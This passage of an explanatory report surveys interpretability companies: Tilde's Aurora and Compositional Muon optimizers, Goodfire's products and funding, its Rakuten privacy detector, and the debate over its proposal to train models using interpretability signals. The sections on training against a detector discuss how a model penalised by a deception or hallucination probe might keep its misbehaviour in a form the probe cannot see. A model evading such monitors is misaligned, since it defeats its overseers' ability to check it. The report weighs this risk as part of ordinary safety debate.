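| NorMuon | 30.1 | 58.7 | 55.1 |
| U-NorMuon | 29.1 | 59.3 | 55.5 |
| Aurora | 38.8 | 59.8 | 57.2 |

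Almost all of Aurora's advantage over Muon comes from MMLU. Guessing gives 25% on this exam, and the other three models did little better. The nine-point jump might mean that the Aurora model had learned more of the material, or that it had learned to handle the multiple-choice format sooner. The small Aurora model scored 24.0%, no better than guessing. The paper gives only one score for each optimizer and test, so readers can't tell how much the scores vary between runs.

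Comparisons between optimizers also depend on tuning, since a badly chosen learning rate can make a good method look poor. The paper's benchmark results differ from those in Tilde's earlier blog post on Aurora, and Dewulf and colleagues attribute the change to better hyperparameter settings. Sieve's comparison with probes had a similar weakness.

The public contest modded-nanoGPT gives a more independent comparison, because its participants have a reason to tune their own methods well. In its optimizer track, they try to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 in as few steps as possible. Aurora alone needed 25 fewer steps than NorMuon, a reduction of less than 1%. Combined with Contra-Muon, another Muon variant, and some other changes, it reached the target in 3,175 steps, a record at the time.

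Aurora's extra calculations add little training time when several chips work together, because the chips can do much of the work while they exchange gradients. On eight chips, the large model trained 1% to 2% more slowly than with Muon. On a single chip, where there is no exchange of gradients, it lost about a quarter of its speed with two rounds and more than a third with three.

Aurora may be more useful for unusual architectures. Its lead over Muon grew steadily as the researchers widened the small model's MLP layers. This fits their explanation, because Muon is more likely to neglect some rows when a matrix is taller. Aurora might therefore let designers use wider layers than they would with Muon, although Tilde has shown this only at the 340-million-parameter scale.

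### Compositional Muon

Tilde's next optimizer addresses another limitation of Muon, which treats each matrix separately even when the model uses two of them only as a pair. In attention, the query matrix W_Q and the key matrix W_K affect the comparison between tokens only through their product, W_Q W_Kᵀ. Ben Keigwin, Li Yang and three colleagues proposed choosing each step by its effect on that product, in *Towards Compositional Steepest Descent* (2026). The documentation of a public implementation, *Compositional Muon (CM)*, gives the update for the query matrix as

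ΔW_Q = −(η/2) msign(m_Q C_K⁻¹) C_K⁻¹

where m_Q is the momentum, msign is Muon's operation of replacing all strengths with 1, and C_K = (W_KᵀW_K)^½ measures the size of the key matrix in each direction. The rule for the key matrix is the same with the roles exchanged.

Suppose the query and key weights are single numbers instead of matrices, with values of 10 and 0.1, so their product is 1. Changing the query weight by 0.1 changes the product by only 0.01, but changing the key weight by the same amount changes it by 1. Compositional Muon divides each weight's step by the size of the other weight. With η = 0.1, it changes the query weight by 0.5 and the key weight by 0.005, and each step changes the product by 0.05.

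### The role of interpretability

Aurora came from looking inside networks during training. Dewulf and colleagues describe a problem they "first observed empirically and then understood mechanistically", and recommend this "bottom-up" approach over designing optimizers from theory alone. Like researchers in mechanistic interpretability, they examined individual neurons and traced a fault to its cause.

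However, they measured the sizes of gradients and activations without investigating what any neuron represents or why a model gives a particular answer. These measurements required neither SAEs nor probes. Engineers who have never worked on interpretability also monitor such quantities when training goes wrong. A customer can judge a faster optimizer from its training curves without knowing how Tilde developed it.

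It is also uncertain whether Aurora is better because it revives dead neurons. U-NorMuon prevented neuron death in all of Tilde's experiments, yet the large model trained with it had a lower average score than the one trained with Muon. Dewulf and colleagues would say that U-NorMuon makes the rows even but also makes the polar factor less accurate. That may be right, but then fixing the dead neurons they diagnosed explains at most part of Aurora's advantage.

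## Other interpretability companies and what researchers think of them

Tilde is one of a small group of interpretability companies founded within a few years of one another. Leap Labs introduced itself in 2023. That December, Eric Ho, who had recently left the recruitment company RippleMatch, argued on the forum LessWrong that for-profit companies could grow faster than non-profits and draw on different resources. According to Contrary Research, an investment firm's research site, the post came out of conversations with Dan Balsam, a RippleMatch colleague who saw startups as a neglected way to expand AI research. Ho and Balsam later founded Goodfire with Tom McGrath, who had started DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024) announced the company's first funding in August 2024, the year Tilde began.

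Guide Labs, which has raised $9.3 million, builds language models that are interpretable by design and released an open one, Steerling-8B, in 2026. Part of each model's computation passes through a layer of recognisable concepts, so an engineer can see which concepts contributed to an answer. But customers have to adopt a new model, whereas a probe or an SAE works on the one they already have. Leap Labs has moved towards science and looks for patterns that models have learned from research data. Other interpretability companies include dmodel and Resect AI. Resect AI raised $25 million in September 2026, about three times Tilde's seed round.

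| Company | Founded | Money raised | What it sells | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilde | 2024 | $8 million | Applied interpretability, by its own description | Open code, SAEs and papers on optimizers |
| Goodfire | 2024 | $207 million in three rounds | A research platform and projects for individual customers | Studies of language and science models, some SAEs |
| Guide Labs | 2023 | $9.3 million | Models designed to be interpretable | An open language model |

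### Goodfire's money and products

Goodfire is by far the largest of these three. In April 2025 it raised $50 million in a round led by Menlo Ventures, with Anthropic among the investors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable in Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. Its $150 million round in February 2026, led by B Capital, valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion. Goodfire has raised about 26 times as much as Tilde. Ho guessed in Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, from July 2025, that fewer than 150 people worldwide worked on interpretability full time, so a company with this much money can employ a noticeable share of the field.

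Its first platform, Ember, came out in December 2024, about a week after Sieve. Ember let developers see which features inside a model were active and turn them up or down. Users soon found that steering had a narrow "sweet spot" between having no effect and producing gibberish.

Balsam later explained the problem using the days of the week in *Thinking in Silico*, a 2026 episode of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*. Models tend to arrange the days in a circle. Steering in a straight line from Monday to Friday passes close to the centre, where activations represent no day and rarely occur in the model. Steering along the circle avoids this, but an SAE that treats each day as a separate feature misses the circle. Goodfire has therefore shifted much of its research from single features to the shapes that groups of features form.

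Goodfire also sells Silico, a platform on which AI agents run interpretability experiments, for $1,000 a month. Goodfire makes little money from individual subscriptions, according to Balsam, and other customers pay it millions for larger projects. Goodfire also works in biology. With the company Prima Mente, it studied a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease and found that the model relied on the lengths of DNA fragments in the blood, which Goodfire presents as a new class of biomarker.

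### The detector for Rakuten

The Japanese internet company Rakuten wanted to filter personal information out of messages to its AI agent before any further processing. For privacy reasons, Goodfire had to train a detector on artificial messages and hope that it would still work on real messages from Rakuten's users, who wrote in both English and Japanese.

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes the design. A copy of Llama 3.1 8B runs alongside the model that answers the user and is used only to read the message. An SAE with 32,768 features decomposes the copy's layer 12 activations. A classifier then uses the feature strengths to label each token as part of a name, address, phone number or email address, or as none of these. Goodfire compared this SAE probe with probes that read the activations directly and with DeBERTa, a much smaller language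 model it had trained for the task.

The SAE probe did better than the other probes, especially on real messages. This was unusual, since Kantamneni and colleagues and DeepMind's team had found little or no advantage for SAE probes. Goodfire suggests several reasons, including the large gap between artificial and real messages, the Japanese text, and its use of a smaller SAE dictionary than most earlier studies. In a test on artificial data, the SAE probe had no advantage on English text alone, which gives some support to the language explanation.

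The SAE probe compared less favourably with DeBERTa, equalling it on exact matches but doing worse on partial ones. If a detector flags seven of the ten tokens in an address, Goodfire's "exact match" measure counts a miss, while "partial match" counts a success because the detector found at least half of the address. Goodfire accepts that fine-tuning a small model is the better choice in some settings, but argues that a customer who already runs the Llama copy can add a probe for something else at almost no extra cost, without disturbing the existing ones.

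Goodfire gives more prominence to a comparison with prompting. When it asked Llama 3.1 8B to find the personal information, the model's F1 score was 51%. F1 combines the share of items found with the share of flagged items that were correct. The SAE probe scored 96% using the same model. But the probe, unlike the prompted model, had been trained on labelled examples, so the gap reflects that training as well as the probe's access to the model's internals. Larger prompted models did about as well as the probe but cost 10 to 500 times as much.

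Rakuten deployed the detector, which Benchify never did with Sieve. Goodfire calls the deployment the first known use of SAEs by a business to guard a language model. For Tilde, the deployment is encouraging evidence that SAEs can be useful in a commercial product, although a company without an SAE could probably have met Rakuten's basic need with DeBERTa.

### Intentional design

Goodfire's most ambitious and most disputed project is to use interpretability during training. McGrath set out the plan in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026). Developers currently train a model, test it, adjust the data and try again. McGrath wants them to see what each training example would teach the model and to choose which parts of that it should learn.

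The essay's example is a text that solves arithmetic problems in the style of a pirate. Training on many such texts improves the model's arithmetic and also teaches it to talk like a pirate. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire gives each SAE feature a score:

score = average over tokens of z (d · g)

Here z is the feature's strength at a token, d is its direction, and g is the gradient with respect to the activation. In a toy model with two numbers per token, suppose the arithmetic feature has direction (1, 0) and strength 1, and the pirate feature has direction (0, 1) and strength 1.5. If the gradient at one token is (0.4, 0.6), the scores are 0.4 for arithmetic and 0.9 for pirate speech, so the model would learn mostly the unwanted pirate speech from this token.

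McGrath reports that deleting the pirate direction from the gradient doesn't stop the model from learning pirate speech, because the model finds another way to represent it. Goodfire's principle is to avoid "fighting backprop" (backpropagation is the procedure that calculates the gradients). Under this principle, a training method should make the intended lesson easier to learn than a workaround. The essay claims that suitable algorithms exist but doesn't describe one for the pirate case.

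Goodfire's main practical result is a training method that it reports halved a model's hallucinations, or false statements presented as fact. Its researchers trained a probe to detect hallucinations and used the probe's output as a reward in reinforcement learning. The probe read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as that copy processed answers from the model being trained. The model being trained therefore couldn't raise its reward just by changing its own activations. It had to change its text, and stating fewer falsehoods was presumably easier than finding ones the probe would miss. Goodfire also reports that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model.

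### Arguments for companies

Researchers who comment on for-profit interpretability mostly focus on Goodfire and rarely on Tilde. They discussed Tilde's Sieve research at length but said little about the company.

One argument for such companies is that their customers give them real problems to work on. When Goodfire announced its seed round, Nick Cammarata, an interpretability researcher formerly at OpenAI, described a "critical gap" between advanced research and practical use. He later joined Goodfire. Marks welcomed Sieve for a similar reason. McGrath says that most proposed benchmarks for interpretability measure things nobody directly cares about, while a company can check whether its tools made a model behave as intended.

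The Rakuten project is some evidence for this view. Few academic researchers would have chosen to train on artificial messages and test on real Japanese ones, and under those conditions SAEs did better than earlier studies had suggested. But customers don't always need interpretability, and Benchify, for example, might have solved its problem with rejection sampling.

Ho has also argued that an independent company can speed up progress by working across laboratories, an argument summarised in Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*. Researchers at Anthropic or Google DeepMind mostly have internal access only to their employer's models. In November 2026 Goodfire gained access to OpenAI, a competitor of its investor Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside groups that would examine OpenAI's models from inside the company,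 along with Apollo Research, METR and Transluce.

Goodfire's role at OpenAI is to monitor and debug training runs. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it also plans to publish findings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that this looked "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI", but he welcomed the extra help with interpretability.

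OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's models had caused security breaches. Goodfire reportedly turned down the offer because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. A sale would have made it much harder for Goodfire to work with OpenAI's competitors.

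### Training against a detector

The main objection is that training on interpretability signals can ruin them. Satya Benson made this case in *Goodfire and training on interpretability* (2026), the day after Goodfire published its plan. If developers penalise a model whenever a probe detects deceptive reasoning, the model may stop reasoning deceptively, or it may carry on in a form the probe can't detect. Both outcomes look the same to the developers. People in AI safety call this kind of training "the most forbidden technique", since it could destroy a tool they need for checking dangerous models. Benson claims more generally that optimisation pressure on any interpretability technique eventually degrades it.

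McGrath accepts that careless versions have this problem. One proposal is to use different tools for training and testing. Training requires tools that need little compute, such as SAEs, because they have to run on every example. A final test can use slower ones, such as AI agents that spend a long time investigating a model's internals. McGrath concedes that this is still hypothetical and that the separation might be incomplete. Many of the best tools rely on the same assumptions about how networks represent concepts, so a model that learned to evade one might evade others as well.

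Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team that lowered the priority of its SAE research, defended Goodfire's right to investigate the question in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). Developers already train models on their behaviour, which is also an imperfect signal, and Nanda sees no reason in principle to treat internals differently. Nanda is also not sure that the tools Benson wants to protect are good enough yet to matter, and doesn't trust any existing lie detector for models.

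Nanda thinks the risk depends heavily on the details of the method. If researchers train a model against a frozen probe, they may still be able to fit a new one afterwards. Nanda worries more about retraining the probe every 100 steps, which constantly pushes the model to become unreadable to any probe. The risk also depends on the purpose. Nanda guesses that using internals to stop a model from writing clumsy code would do less damage than using them to make it honest, because auditors most need to detect dishonesty.

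One commenter replied that it was essential for developers to keep a detector out of training, because if training against a model's internals makes the visible bad behaviour disappear, there may be no other way to tell whether the problem has gone. The commenter also expected companies to adopt any profitable technique until someone proved it harmful. Nanda answered that the harm would be easy to prove if it occurred, so research on the question was urgent.

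Results so far are mixed. Balsam says models sometimes evade a probe and sometimes don't, and suspects probes may survive training on preferences between answers but fail during long reinforcement learning. These findings give little support to a complete ban on research, but they also give developers of powerful models little reason to rely on the method yet. Goodfire's founders have said it probably shouldn't be used on the most advanced models for now.

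### Customers, publication and trust

Much of the risk depends on who buys the technique. In *themanxloiner's shortform*, a forum thread about Goodfire's $150 million round, McGrath called it "highly unlikely" that leading AI laboratories would become Goodfire's primary customers. McGrath argued that there are only a few such laboratories, that they would want exclusive rights, and that they could develop the technology themselves instead of buying it from Goodfire. McGrath would support using the technique in a frontier training run only if there were a strong solution to the problem of keeping training and testing tools separate. McGrath also promised that Goodfire would not work on self-improving superintelligence.

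Nanda also thought the laboratories would be poor customers and doubted that any of them would pay more than about $25 million for such a method. A sceptic in the discussion couldn't see where else investors expected the profits to come from. Nanda suggested valuable scientific discoveries or sales to companies that adapt open models. There are more of these companies than laboratories, and they have less expertise.

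Nine months later, Goodfire was working inside OpenAI. This doesn't break McGrath's promise, which expressly allowed selling monitoring tools to the laboratories. But if Goodfire's findings lead OpenAI's researchers to change how they train a model, interpretability is influencing training through the researchers' decisions. That is safer than giving the probe's output directly to the optimiser, but if the process is repeated many times, it could still favour models whose faults the tools don't detect.

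Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. This status doesn't oblige it to publish its research. In the 2026 episode *Don't Fight Backprop* of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Balsam and McGrath discussed how they decide what to publish and when. Balsam later said on the same podcast that Goodfire had published "nearly all" of its research and believed in open science. But the company sells some of its practical knowledge through Silico, whose instructions include Goodfire researchers' judgement about experiments.

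A critic in the forum thread gave another reason for caution, saying that Goodfire had asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, some of them secret. McGrath declined to discuss the details but replied that Goodfire's standard paperwork no longer included such terms, and accepted that the company would lose some trust over the matter. Such agreements could make public information about a company less reliable, since former employees are among the few people who could say whether it was withholding unfavourable results.

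The dispute over training has little bearing on Tilde's published work. Aurora changes how a network learns by evening out the updates to its neurons. It doesn't reward a model for passing a detector of lies or other bad behaviour, so it creates no particular pressure for the model to learn to evade one.

### The turn to practical tests

Researchers outside these companies have also begun to judge interpretability by its uses. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025, Nanda and colleagues explained that their DeepMind team had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team now starts with a problem that matters for AI safety, chooses a task on which it can measure progress, and tries simple methods first.

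Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year later. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update*, from 3 December 2026, shifts the team's focus from fully explaining neural networks to safety work that can produce results within 18 months. The team had found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms. It was having more success translating internal activity into ordinary text, and Anthropic now uses monitors based on such tools on its working models. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

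Goodfire still hopes for the fuller explanation. In October 2026 Cammarata published a 26,000-word essay arguing that neural networks may be easier to understand than researchers had thought. It drew praise and scepticism, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Balsam thinks the field has become good at reading networks but hasn't learned to reorganise them. He regards steering as "cheating". Steering can prove that researchers have found a mechanism that matters, but it leaves the fault in the model.
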